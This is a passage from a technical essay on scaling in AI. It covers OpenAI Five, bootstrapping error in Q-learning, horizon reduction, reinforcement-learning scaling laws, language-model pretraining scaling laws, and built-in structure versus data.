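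The reward was the largest human contribution to OpenAI Five. The program earned reward for winning and for things like killing enemies and collecting resources, and lost reward when its heroes died. Team members who knew the game chose these signals at the start. The program subtracted the other team's reward from its own, and in an early version, training gradually shifted each hero's objective from its own reward to the team's average.

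OpenAI (2018) trained a program without shaped rewards in a simpler version of Dota with one player on each side. The program received a reward only for winning. It learned about ten times more slowly and reached the level of semi-professionals, below OpenAI's best program for that version. Shaped rewards may bias a policy towards things that only resemble winning, but in this experiment their benefits outweighed that bias, because they arrive much sooner and make it easier to tell which actions helped.

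### The 2019 results and the role of scale

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, if the 3,140 games its opponents abandoned are counted as wins. Without those, it won 99%. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once.

All these games used a restricted version of Dota, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without items that let a player control several units at once. OpenAI had tried training with up to 25 heroes. The program reached about the 95th percentile of human players with the added heroes, but it was not improving fast enough to reach a professional level with them before the match.

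OpenAI chose Dota because existing methods seemed unable to solve it, and expected to need sophisticated new ideas. It concluded instead that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale". An earlier version of its system lost to professionals in August 2018, and OpenAI attributes the later improvement mainly to eight times as much training computation. This strongly supports Sutton's thesis, particularly because the researchers had expected the opposite.

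A later experiment complicates the conclusion. During the ten months of training, OpenAI changed the network, the reward and the inputs more than twenty times, and Dota's publisher also changed the game. Berner and colleagues then trained a new program from scratch using only the final design. After two months, with about a fifth of the computation, it was winning over 98% of its games against the version that had beaten the world champions. The final design incorporated what people had learned during the first run, and that knowledge improved performance more than the other four-fifths of the computation did.

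### From games to general intelligence

Berner and colleagues suggest that their methods could solve any two-team competitive game if a computer can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it at once. That is a large class of problems, but it excludes most of what an educated adult does. A teacher preparing a lesson has no exact simulator of the pupils, no opponent of equal skill and no score at the end. OpenAI acknowledged that the amount of experience its program needed can be impractical to collect outside simulation.

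The simulator does not have to be perfect. OpenAI used the same training system to train a policy entirely in simulation to turn a block with a robotic hand, and the policy then worked on a physical hand. But people still had to write a simulator close enough to reality and decide what counted as success.

The learned skills were also much narrower than the methods. DeepMind trained separate AlphaZero networks for chess, shogi and Go, and Marcus saw no evidence that the system could transfer what it learned in one game to another. He observed that a human Go player can switch to a board of a different size, or try to lose on purpose, without relearning the game. OpenAI Five showed a little transfer. It had trained only with copies of itself but could cooperate with human teammates, which surprised its developers. However, this was a new situation within the same game, which is far from learning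 an unfamiliar task.

DeepMind later tried to produce that ability by training agents on many tasks at once. In 2021 it introduced XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world that can generate a huge variety of games. Its 2023 agent AdA, short for Adaptive Agent, trained in a larger version with around 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. In a typical task, the agent has to discover that bringing two objects together turns them into a third, then use this to reach a goal. It gets several attempts at each task, and its memory carries over between them.

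After training, AdA could solve new XLand tasks within a few minutes, about as fast as human players, without changing its weights. It experimented on its first attempts and used what it found on later ones. Larger networks, longer memories and a wider range of training tasks all helped. In this case, scaling improved both skill at a fixed game and the ability to learn, which is closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence.

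AdA still depended heavily on its designers, who built the task generator and a curriculum that selected tasks of suitable difficulty. Its test tasks were new, but they had the same physics, kinds of objects and rule format as its training tasks. Ebtekar and colleagues' counting argument also applies here, since success on one collection of tasks does not determine how a learner generalizes to tasks of a different kind.

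SIMA 2 (2025), a more recent DeepMind agent, overcomes some of these limits. It follows spoken or written instructions in commercial video games, including games it was not trained on, and can improve through its own practice. However, it is built around Gemini, a language model pretrained on large amounts of human-made data, and it also learned from recordings of people playing. When SIMA 2 practices, Gemini proposes the tasks and judges the results. Much of SIMA 2's breadth therefore comes from human knowledge, which AlphaZero did not use.

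## Controlled experiments on scaling reinforcement learning

AlphaZero and OpenAI Five gained their skill through enormous amounts of computation, but their developers changed the algorithm, the network and the length of training together, so it is hard to tell what each contributed. Several research groups have since run controlled experiments that keep the task fixed and vary the data, the network or the amount of training. Some of these experiments directly test whether estimator bias can stop an algorithm from improving. Bootstrapping is the main suspected cause, because it trains a network towards targets that include the network's own errors.

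### How errors build up in Q-learning

Q-learning trains a network Q(s, a) to predict the return from taking action a in situation s and choosing the best actions from then on. If the predictions are right, the agent only has to pick the action with the highest Q. When action a earns reward r and leads to situation s′, the target for Q(s, a) is

y = r + γ × max over a′ of Q̄(s′, a′)

where Q̄ is a slightly older copy of the network. Gradient descent then reduces (Q(s, a) − y)². Researchers call this temporal-difference (TD) learning, because it compares predictions made at successive moments.

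Q-learning can compute its target from a single recorded step, called a transition, whoever chose the action. It can therefore reuse old data or learn from another agent's behavior, which makes it an off-policy method. On-policy methods such as REINFORCE and PPO need fresh experience from the current policy, which is easy to collect in Go but hard to collect in robotics. The RL researcher Seohong Park points out in the essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable* that off-policy RL has taught a robot dog to walk in 20 minutes, while a robot would need months to gather as much experience as developers use for RL on a language model.

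The drawback is that most of the target is a guess. Suppose the discount γ is 0.999, and each backup, meaning each step in which a prediction moves to its target, leaves the prediction 0.01 too high. The prediction for s then contains its own error of 0.01 plus 0.999 times the error for s′, which contains 0.999 times the error for the situation after that, and so on. The total is

0.01 × (1 + 0.999 + 0.999² + …) = 0.01 / (1 − 0.999) = 10

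The network can thus be within 0.01 of its targets everywhere and still be off by 10, so the training loss gives no warning.

An n-step return reduces the number of guesses by adding up n actual rewards before it bootstraps. With n = 50, the error passes through one backup for every 50 steps:

0.01 / (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) ≈ 0.2

An error of 10 in the value estimates does no harm if it is the same for every action, since the agent only compares actions. But the differences the agent has to detect can be small. If each step gives a reward of −1, the discount factor is 0.999 and the goal is 1,000 steps away, wasting one step lowers the discounted return by only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

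The errors build up this much only if they tend to have the same sign. If they were independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, the standard deviation of their discounted sum would be just 0.22. But the "max" in the target favors predictions that are too high, as in alpha-beta search, so Q-learning turns variance into bias. A common remedy is to train two networks and use the lower of their predictions.

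Longer returns bring back some variance, and their rewards reflect the possibly poor choices of whoever collected the data. Researchers have long studied this trade-off in RL theory, for example in *Bias-Variance Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates* (Kearns and Singh, 2000).

### A billion transitions

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, asked whether existing off-policy methods could solve hard tasks if they had practically unlimited data. They chose four simulated tasks. In three of them, a robot arm has to move eight cubes to given positions or solve a puzzle with 20 or 24 buttons, based on the game Lights Out, in which pressing a button also switches its neighbors. In the fourth, a humanoid has to walk through a giant maze.

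For each task, scripts generated up to a billion transitions, a thousand times the usual amount, by moving random cubes, pressing random buttons or walking to random places. The scripts did not use the goals on which Park and colleagues later tested the agents, and the agents could not collect any data themselves. To remove other sources of difficulty, the team gave the agents exact positions instead of camera images and left out goals that might require skills not covered by the data.

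They tested four standard methods. IQL and SAC+BC use one-step bootstrapping, contrastive RL learns to tell which situations follow from an action, and the fourth method imitates the data. None solved all four tasks, and none ever succeeded with the eight cubes. On the 20-button puzzle, SAC+BC succeeded in 17% of attempts after training on a million transitions and 16% after a billion. In both cases it usually reached one of the five test goals and never reached the other four.

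The same methods generally improved with more data on versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, so the data were not the problem. Park and colleagues then tried nine changes to SAC+BC, including networks with up to 591 million parameters, transformers, lower learning rates, larger batches and five times as much training. Some helped in the maze, but none made much difference across all the tasks.

Tasks with fewer objects are simpler as well as shorter, so this comparison does not prove that length is the problem. A second experiment isolates length better. An agent passes through a row of states, each with one correct and one incorrect action, and any mistake sends it back to the start. Park and colleagues varied the number of states from 256 to 4,096 and compared one-step Q-learning with a 64-step version. Both came about equally close to their training targets, but the one-step version's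 value estimates were much further from the true values, especially in states far from the goal. It also succeeded less often as the row grew longer. A larger network or a lower learning rate helped little or not at all. The data suited the 64-step version because it consisted of runs of 64 correct or 64 incorrect actions, so the experiment shows the benefit of fewer backups without the usual drawback of learning from another policy's poor choices.

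### Shortening the horizon

The only type of change that helped substantially across the tasks was to shorten the horizon, the number of steps over which the agent must estimate values or plan actions. Park and colleagues shortened it by using n-step returns, with n set to 25 for the puzzles and 50 for the other tasks. They also shortened it by splitting the policy into two levels, one that proposes a subgoal n steps ahead and one that chooses the actions to get there.

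Their own method, SHARSA, does both. Its upper level imitates the data to propose 32 subgoals and picks the one with the highest value under an n-step value function. Its lower level imitates the actions that led to such subgoals. The table shows success rates after training on a billion transitions.

| Task | SAC+BC, one-step | SAC+BC, n-step | Two-level imitation | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
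| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 27 | 21 |
| Puzzle, 20 buttons | 16 | 71 | 5 | 96 |
| Puzzle, 24 buttons | 16 | 36 | 4 | 71 |

On the puzzles, switching to n-step returns made a large difference, even though the network and the rest of the training objective stayed the same. In the maze, with 100 million transitions, n-step returns raised SAC+BC's success rate from 36% to 91%. This is good evidence that bootstrapping limited the one-step method, and that a thousand times more data could not make up for it.

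The cube results show that estimator bias is only part of the explanation. N-step returns did not help there, while two-level imitation, which has no value function and therefore no bootstrapped targets, rose from 0% to 27%. The obstacle in this case is what the network has to represent. Park and colleagues explain that even with perfect values, a policy must learn which action suits each combination of situation and distant goal, and that this relationship gets more complicated as the goal gets further away. Subgoals break the relationship into easier parts.

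No method mastered all four tasks. SHARSA reached 36% on the cubes with 100 million transitions but did worse with a billion. Shortening the horizon reduces the number of backups only by a fixed factor, so errors will build up again if the task becomes long enough.

### Do the large successes avoid bootstrapping?

*Q-learning is not yet scalable* extends this argument to the history of RL. AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero learned board games from final results. OpenAI Five and most RL on language models use on-policy policy gradients. Park knows of no success on that scale that relied on one-step TD learning, and asks readers for counterexamples. Park estimates that current Q-learning does not scale readily to problems with more than about 100 meaningful decisions.

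The claim is convincing for one-step bootstrapping but too strong for bootstrapping in general. OpenAI Five also bootstrapped, but its generalized advantage estimation, with λ = 0.95, spread each estimate over many steps. If a critic trained on similarly weighted returns made the same error of 0.01 per backup with a discount of 0.999, the error would build up to about 0.5 instead of 10. The historical pattern could also have another explanation. New experience is easy to generate for board games and language models, so developers there had less reason to use off-policy methods.

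Work on scaling laws is the most direct challenge to the idea that TD learning does not scale. A few months before Park's paper, Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, studied three one-task-at-a-time learners on simulated control problems. They varied the number of gradient updates per transition, σ, and found that the data needed to reach a given level of performance follows

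D ≈ D_min + (β/σ)^α

where D_min, β and α are constants that depend on the task and the target level. More computation on each transition reduces the second term, so computation can replace some data, but never brings the total below D_min. Small runs predicted the needs of larger ones well, provided that the batch size and learning rate fell as σ rose.

*Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025) added a similar term for model size, so that larger networks also need less data. On four tasks, the formula's predictions were off by 18% on average when extrapolated to larger models and more updates. Scaling only the number of updates took 26% more data to reach the same performance as scaling both together, and scaling only the model took 11% more.

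These results are compatible with Park's, because the two groups mean different things by scaling. Rybkin and Fu measured the resources a method needs to reach a level of performance it is capable of. Park asked whether more resources let a method solve longer tasks. A method can become predictably more efficient on short tasks and still fail on long ones.

### Very deep networks without bootstrapping

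Another possible reply is that the networks in RL have been too small. They usually have two to five layers, while large language models can have more than a hundred. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz et al., 2025) trained networks of up to 1,024 layers using contrastive RL. The agents explored without demonstrations or hand-designed rewards. Given a situation and an action, the critic learns to distinguish a situation that came later in the same episode from situations in other episodes. The correct match comes from the recorded episode, so the training target does not include the critic's own predictions.

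Increasing the depth from 4 to 64 layers improved performance two to five times on robot-arm tasks, more than 20 times in some long mazes and more than 50 times on some humanoid tasks. The gains often came in jumps. With 4 layers, the humanoid threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked there. In a maze with a wall in the way, a humanoid with 64 layers fell over, while one with 256 learned to vault the wall. Depth also helped more than width, since 8-layer networks outperformed the widest 4-layer networks in all three environments where they were compared.

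This fits Park's explanation better than it refutes it, because the method that gained so much from depth avoids TD learning. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard et al., 2026) reports that other kinds of goal-reaching methods had not benefited consistently from deeper networks. But avoiding TD learning is not enough. Contrastive RL also failed with Park's eight cubes, though it used much shallower networks there and could not gather its own data, and *Survival Reinforcement Learning* found that even very deep versions struggle over long distances. The paper attributes this to the contrastive objective, which pushes apart the network's representations of similar situations and so loses information about which places are close to each other.

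Their alternative treats reaching the goal as an event that may happen at any future step. The network estimates the probability that it happens at each step, given that it has not happened yet, and learns from recorded episodes, including those that end before the agent reaches the goal. This method did two to eight times better than contrastive RL on long walking tasks. An early version rewarded only fast arrival, so the humanoid lunged at the target and fell over, and the team had to redefine success as staying at the goal for several steps in a row. The estimates may have been fine, but the objective left out something the designers wanted, which averaging could not have fixed.

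### Scaling laws for an actor-critic method

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, October 2026) tested more broadly whether RL scales predictably. Its four authors, all at Google DeepMind, used A2C, an on-policy method that trains a policy and a critic together. A2C collects experience 16 steps at a time and uses the critic to estimate the rewards that follow. They trained it separately on two games that generate new levels automatically. Starpilot is a space shooter, and in Craftax the player gathers resources, fights enemies and descends through levels.

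The first problem was measuring progress. Game designers choose rewards for many reasons, so a small improvement in skill may bring a large reward while a difficult one brings almost nothing. Andy Jones avoided this in 2021 by using Elo ratings for AlphaZero-style agents. He found that ratings rose predictably with training computation, and that this relationship changed predictably with the size of the game. In 2023, Jacob Hilton and colleagues proposed a measure for single-player games called "intrinsic performance", which rates an agent by the least computation needed to train an equally good one. This measure helps to choose the best model size, but it cannot predict how well a larger run will play, because it defines performance in terms of computation.

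Zheng and colleagues adapted Elo ratings to single-player games. Each trained agent played the same 1,024 reserved levels, and for any two agents, the one with the higher return on a level counted as the winner. A statistical model converted the results into ratings, with a random player rated zero. They fitted the following laws, where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training and model size is the number of operations per frame of the game.

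| | Starpilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 241 log₁₀ C − 3,186 | 224 log₁₀ C − 1,987 |
| Best model size grows as | C^0.44 | C^0.43 |
| Best batch size grows as | C^0.39 | C^0.26 |

In Craftax, ten times more computation adds 224 points, enough for the new agent to beat the old one on about 78% of levels. The best use of that computation is to train a model about 2.7 times larger on about 3.7 times as many frames. When laws were fitted to the average return instead, they extrapolated badly in Starpilot and fit even the existing data poorly in Craftax.

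The team fitted the Elo laws to runs of up to 10¹⁷ operations and then tested them on larger ones. At 10¹⁸ operations, the predictions were 41 points too high in Starpilot and 45 too low in Craftax. At 10¹⁹, they were about 80 points too high in both. Each of the largest runs did about as well as the law predicted for less than half the computation. Two games are too few to show that progress is slowing, but it must slow eventually, because agents that all achieve the maximum return would tie on every level.

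The largest Craftax run scored 54.0% using 135 billion frames. The best earlier published result was 20.6%, from a system that used 4 billion. A simple algorithm more than doubled the record, mainly because the run was better planned and much larger. Craftax has long episodes and the algorithm's critic bootstraps, so this result counts against any general rule that bootstrapping prevents scaling. However, the critic bootstraps after up to 16 steps, which builds up far less error than bootstrapping after one.

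### Ray interference

The overall trend in Craftax was smooth, but the ranking of two model sizes changed with the amount of computation. The larger model did better than the smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴, and better again at 10¹⁵.

Zheng and colleagues trace this to the rules of the game. On most levels, the player must defeat at least eight enemies to open the door to the next level, but on the first level the door to the dungeon is always open. Fighting is easier to learn than finding the door, which is surrounded by stone, so the agents learned to fight first. Once they discovered the dungeon, which offers more reward, they headed straight for it and stopped fighting. They were replacing one skill with another, so they did not need a larger network. The smaller model had the advantage because it could train on more frames with the same amount of computation. Records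 of what the agents achieved during training support this account, although the team presents it as a conjecture.

The pattern resembles ray interference, which Tom Schaul and colleagues described in 2019. Progress on one source of reward can suppress learning about another, because the policy determines which experience the agent collects. If an agent heads for the dungeon in 99% of episodes and fights in 1%, an improvement in fighting has only a hundredth of the weight in the policy gradient that it would have if the agent always fought. The exact gradient has this property too, so neither sampling variance nor estimator bias is the cause. A language model trained on a fixed collection of text does not have this problem, because it keeps seeing examples of skills it has already learned.

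Zheng and colleagues conclude that scaling laws need not exist for every RL environment, because an environment's rules can interact with the learning process in ways that a smooth curve does not capture. The evidence from Craftax is modest, since the reversal was temporary and the fitted law still predicted the best model size at 10¹⁸ operations to within 3%. But a game could make an earlier skill temporarily useless at every new level, and small experiments would then be a poor guide to large ones. The study tested only A2C, so a different algorithm might also avoid the reversal.

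### Larger batches and persistent bias

Varying the batch size most directly tests the idea that computation helps by averaging away noise. In A2C, the best batch size grew by a factor of 1.8 to 2.5 for every tenfold increase in training computation. This supports OpenAI's suspicion, from its Dota experiments, that averaging becomes more useful in longer runs.

In one-step TD learning, averaging over larger batches can harm small networks. Fu and colleagues trained networks of different widths to control simulated robots, using batches of 4 to 4,096 transitions. Larger batches reduced the noise in the gradient and brought every network closer to its targets on the training data, but the smaller networks often got worse on new transitions. Fu and colleagues call this TD-overfitting. A small network has to use the same features for many different situations, so a change that improves one prediction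 makes others worse. Those predictions then become targets, so a more precise gradient takes the network further in the wrong direction.

To check this explanation, they trained a second network to copy the targets without influencing them. When the targets came from a small network, even a large copy did poorly on new transitions. When they came from a large network, a small copy could match them quite well. The poor performance was therefore mainly due to the targets. Larger networks produced better targets and could use larger batches. At the highest update rate, the best batch size differed about fortyfold between the smallest and largest networks. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in contrastive RL, where larger batches barely helped 4-layer networks but clearly helped deep ones. Since their method does not bootstrap, poor TD targets cannot be the only reason small networks benefit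 less from larger batches.

In the formula for averaging, b² + σ²/N, the bias b is fixed, but in TD learning it changes during training. Using more computation for a larger network may reduce the bias, while using it for a larger batch may increase the bias if the network is too small. On Park's long tasks, neither a larger network nor more data reduced the resulting errors enough, but a small change to the target often did. The change only required choosing how many steps to look ahead, not any knowledge of cubes or mazes. The results therefore support general algorithms more than they support adding computation to whatever algorithm is already in use.

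Using less bootstrapping usually requires collecting more experience. The agents in these studies practiced in simulators or learned from human-written scripts, and each trained network handled a single environment. A robot collecting ten frames a second would need about 430 years to gather the 135 billion frames used in the largest Craftax run.

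## Pretraining on text and images

A network trained on human-made data does not have to spend a long time gathering its own experience. The internet already holds trillions of words and billions of pictures, and a network can learn from them by a very simple rule, which is to predict the part it has not yet seen. No other simple algorithm has scaled further. Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) reports that GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation to train, nearly five times as much as OpenAI Five's main run, and developers have since used far more. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence this one process produces.

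### Next-token prediction

A language model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss over a text of T tokens is

loss = −(1/T) × Σ over t of log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token that actually came at position t. Suppose the model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three successive tokens. With logarithms to base 2, their losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits, an average of 2. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains that these are bits in the literal sense. A technique called arithmetic coding can store a text in almost exactly as many bits as its total loss, and anyone with the same model can recover it. Better prediction is therefore better compression.

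Developers usually calculate the loss with natural logarithms, which give 1.39 instead of 2 bits. They also report perplexity, the exponential of that loss. Here the perplexity is 4, meaning that the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Some of the loss is unavoidable. If "tea" follows a certain phrase in 70% of cases and "coffee" in the other 30%, a model does best by predicting exactly those probabilities. Its average loss is then 0.61, and a larger network or longer training run won't lower it.

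The gradient from a random batch is correct on average because the loss on the whole dataset is itself an average. With n sequences and a loss ℓᵢ for each,

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ(θ), so ∇L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

A program that picks a sequence at random gets each ∇ℓᵢ with probability 1/n, so its expected gradient is ∇L. Suppose four sequences give gradients of 3, −1, 2 and 0 for some parameter, with a mean of 1. The six possible batches of two have mean gradients of 1, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 1, which also average 1. One of the six has the opposite sign from the overall mean, which happens less often with larger batches.

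This signal is much better than the one REINFORCE receives. Every token supplies a target, so the model does not have to find a reward by chance. The targets come from the text rather than the network's own estimates, so errors cannot build up as they do in Q-learning.

In practice, most developers use optimizers such as Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so the average step need not follow the true gradient. An extreme version that kept only the gradient's sign would, on average, not move a parameter whose gradient was 3 half the time and −1 the other half, although its mean gradient is 1. Practitioners accept this bias for faster training, much as they accept clipping in PPO. The derivation also covers only the collected text and doesn't show whether that text represents the world.

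### Scaling laws

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss falls as a power of its size, its data and its training computation. Branwen quotes the version fitted to the GPT-3 models:

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is computation in petaflop/s-days. For GPT-3 this gives 1.73. Ten times more computation lowers the loss by about 10%, and halving it would take about two million times more.

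A formula of this kind heads for zero, which is impossible for text that nobody could predict perfectly. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind added a floor in 2022, in the paper that introduced the model Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the irreducible loss. They estimated E at 1.69 and the exponents α and β at 0.34 and 0.28. The formula implied that developers had made their models too large for the amount of text they used. For DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, it predicts a loss of 1.99. For Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and nearly five times the text but used similar compute, it predicts 1.94, and Chinchilla did outperform Gopher. The value of E is uncertain, since the research group Epoch AI got about 1.82 when it refitted the published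 data in 2024.

The formula looks like b² + σ²/N with an extra term, but its data term shrinks far more slowly than σ²/N. Doubling the number of independent samples halves the variance of their average, while halving B/D^0.28 takes about 12 times as much text. A plausible reason is that more text not only cancels noise but also brings in rarer and rarer patterns, and learning each one improves only a few predictions.

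Developers no longer follow the Chinchilla recipe closely. Patel and Han (2026) report in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that leading models train on up to 100 times more text than the recipe calls for at their size, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. Whether the curves would continue was in doubt until November 2026, when OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. This means perplexity fell by roughly 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second.

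Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, thinks the chart confirms his title, though he would like to see it with training computation on the horizontal axis. That omission is serious, because a plot against dates cannot test a scaling law. The long flat stretch may reflect OpenAI's difficulties more than any limit of pretraining. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the sample of code was small, and that a change in how the models split text into tokens may have distorted the earlier comparisons. Still, the steep part of the curve is hard to reconcile with the view that pretraining had plateaued.

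### The scaling hypothesis

Scaling laws predict loss, which matters little in itself. In response to GPT-3, Branwen argued that lower loss brings general intelligence. The strong scaling hypothesis holds that once researchers have an architecture they can apply uniformly, like the transformer, they need only train ever larger networks on diverse data, and sophisticated behavior will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all of it. Branwen contrasts this with a weaker version, attributed to DeepMind at the time, in which scale matters but researchers must still invent the parts of a mind one by one.

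The argument starts with an untrained model, which needs 8 bits to predict each character. Learning which letters are common brings that down to about 5, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. Learning associations between words, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington", brings it below 3. By about 2 bits, the model's sentences have begun to make sense, and between 1 and 2, a short passage can sound human.

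From then on, the remaining mistakes concern meaning, and they hardly affect the average loss. A model that picks "he" or "she" at random for a character called Janelle adds one bit to the loss each time. If that happens once in a thousand characters of text, it adds only 0.001 bits per character, but to avoid it the model has to keep track of who is who. Branwen puts human performance near 0.7 bits per character and argues that the gap between a good model and a person consists of such cases, such as whether ice cream melts in a freezer, whether someone who died ten sentences ago can speak, or what a dinner guest is scheming to achieve. These last improvements are the most valuable, and a model can make them only by understanding the text.

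Branwen argues that memorizing sums is easier for a network at first, but that with enough varied data, a procedure for addition becomes the simpler solution, because a table of sums grows with every new example and the procedure does not. GPT-3 gave this some support. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to, and it did this much better than GPT-2.

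The argument shows that perfect prediction would require understanding, but not that a real model can achieve it, just as AIXI's being intelligent by definition doesn't show that a real system can match it. Branwen raises the same worry, since a real model might need more text than exists or spend all its capacity on surface details. Human-level prediction has also turned out to be a poor benchmark. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had people guess the next token of ordinary web text and found that they did worse than even a small version of GPT-3. Models therefore reached human-level prediction years before anything like human-level reasoning. A model can make up for mistakes about meaning by knowing more names, phrases and formats than any person does. Branwen's prediction that abilities would keep appearing as the loss fell has held up much better than the idea of a threshold at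 human loss.

### Built-in structure against data

Images test more cleanly how far data can replace design, because researchers have trained networks with more and less built-in structure on the same images. The vision transformer, which Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced in 2020, drops most of the assumptions behind convolution, Brooks's first example of human ingenuity. It cuts an image into small squares, commonly 16 pixels wide, processes them like a sequence of words, and learns how they relate.

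When the team trained the vision transformer on ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled photographs, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. With 300 million images, it did better than they did. The largest vision transformer reached 88.55% on ImageNet, compared with 87.54% for a leading convolutional network, and used about a quarter of the computation. This is the same pattern as methods A and B in the first section, where the biased method, here convolution, does better when there are few samples.

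In 2023, however, Samuel Smith and colleagues at DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion images and reached 90.4%, matching vision transformers trained with similar amounts of compute. If convolution were a bias like B's, which more data cannot remove, the convolutional networks should have fallen further behind. Convolution's assumptions seem close enough to true of photographs that they neither limit a large network nor help it much. Neither Sutton's warning that built-in structure eventually gets in the way nor Brooks's suggestion that it is indispensable applies here.

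Removing still more structure, even a modest assumption about images, greatly lowers accuracy on a budget that an academic group can afford. A multilayer perceptron connects every input to every unit and has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbors. *Scaling MLPs* (2023) pretrained such networks on a large image collection and got 95% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, which is far better than without pretraining. On ImageNet with corrected labels they reached only 58%, while the largest vision transformer of 2020 had scored about 91%. The perceptrons used much less computation, so the comparison does not show how accurate they would become with more.

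Built-in structure keeps its advantage best where the assumption behind it is exactly true. The laws of physics do not change when a scene is rotated, and an equivariant network builds this in, so rotating its input rotates its output. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024) compared such a network with an ordinary transformer at predicting how rigid objects move and collide. The ordinary network needed more data, but it closed that gap when trained for long enough on rotated copies of the examples. When both networks used the same amount of computation, the equivariant one did better at every amount tested. The rotated copies also rely on human knowledge, since someone has to know that rotation doesn't change the physics, but they put that knowledge in the data instead of the architecture.

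*Scaling Laws and Symmetry* (2025) went further, finding in a study of the forces between atoms that equivariant networks had better scaling exponents as well as lower errors. If built-in structure reduces the computation needed by a fixed factor of three, a plain network can match it by using three times as much. Suppose instead that the error falls as C^(−0.12) with the symmetry and C^(−0.10) without it, where C is the amount of computation. Then the plain network needs C^1.2 to reach the error that the equivariant network reaches with C, which is 16 times as much computation when C is a million and 250 times as much when C is a trillion. In that case the value of built-in knowledge rises with scale, the opposite of what the Bitter Lesson predicts. Language has no exact symmetry of this kind, which may be one reason plain architectures have done so well there.

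### Computation and better algorithms

Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, so leading models differ from older ones in more than size. Kaplan was lead author on the 2020 scaling laws paper and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

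Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, offer a public estimate. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, and then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training computation) + b

where b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. Three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from computation alone, a developer would have to multiply it by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. Put the other way round, the computation needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

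The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to a fiftyfold one depending on which Llama family k is taken from. If the central figures are right, algorithms contributed about 0.3 of the 0.55 points that the best models gained each year. Fourfold yearly growth in computation would contribute 0.168 × ln 4, or 0.23, nearly all of the rest. Algorithms would then be slightly more important than computation, which is a weaker claim than Kaplan's.

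In these estimates, "algorithm" includes several things, including data and models. Patel and Han tried to separate these two by training small models with every combination of the open recipes and open datasets of 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over that period, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were largely independent, so together they made training about 44 times more efficient, or slightly less than a doubling each year.

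That is much less than sixfold a year, for at least two reasons. First, Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations, and Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help only in large runs. His invented example is a design that reduces the compute needed by 10% at 10²⁰ operations but cuts it to a quarter at 10²⁵. Patel and Han make the related point, about their own result, that the main achievement of model research was to keep very large training runs from breaking down. Second, they looked only at pretraining, whereas Ho and colleagues' scores include the effects of everything that comes after it.

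Training after pretraining has become very important. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives some of Kaplan's figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, thanks to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The companies measure loss on different data and the test conditions varied, so small differences mean little. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov finds the same effect in open-weight models. At equal perplexity, newer models improved about half as fast as the best open models did overall.

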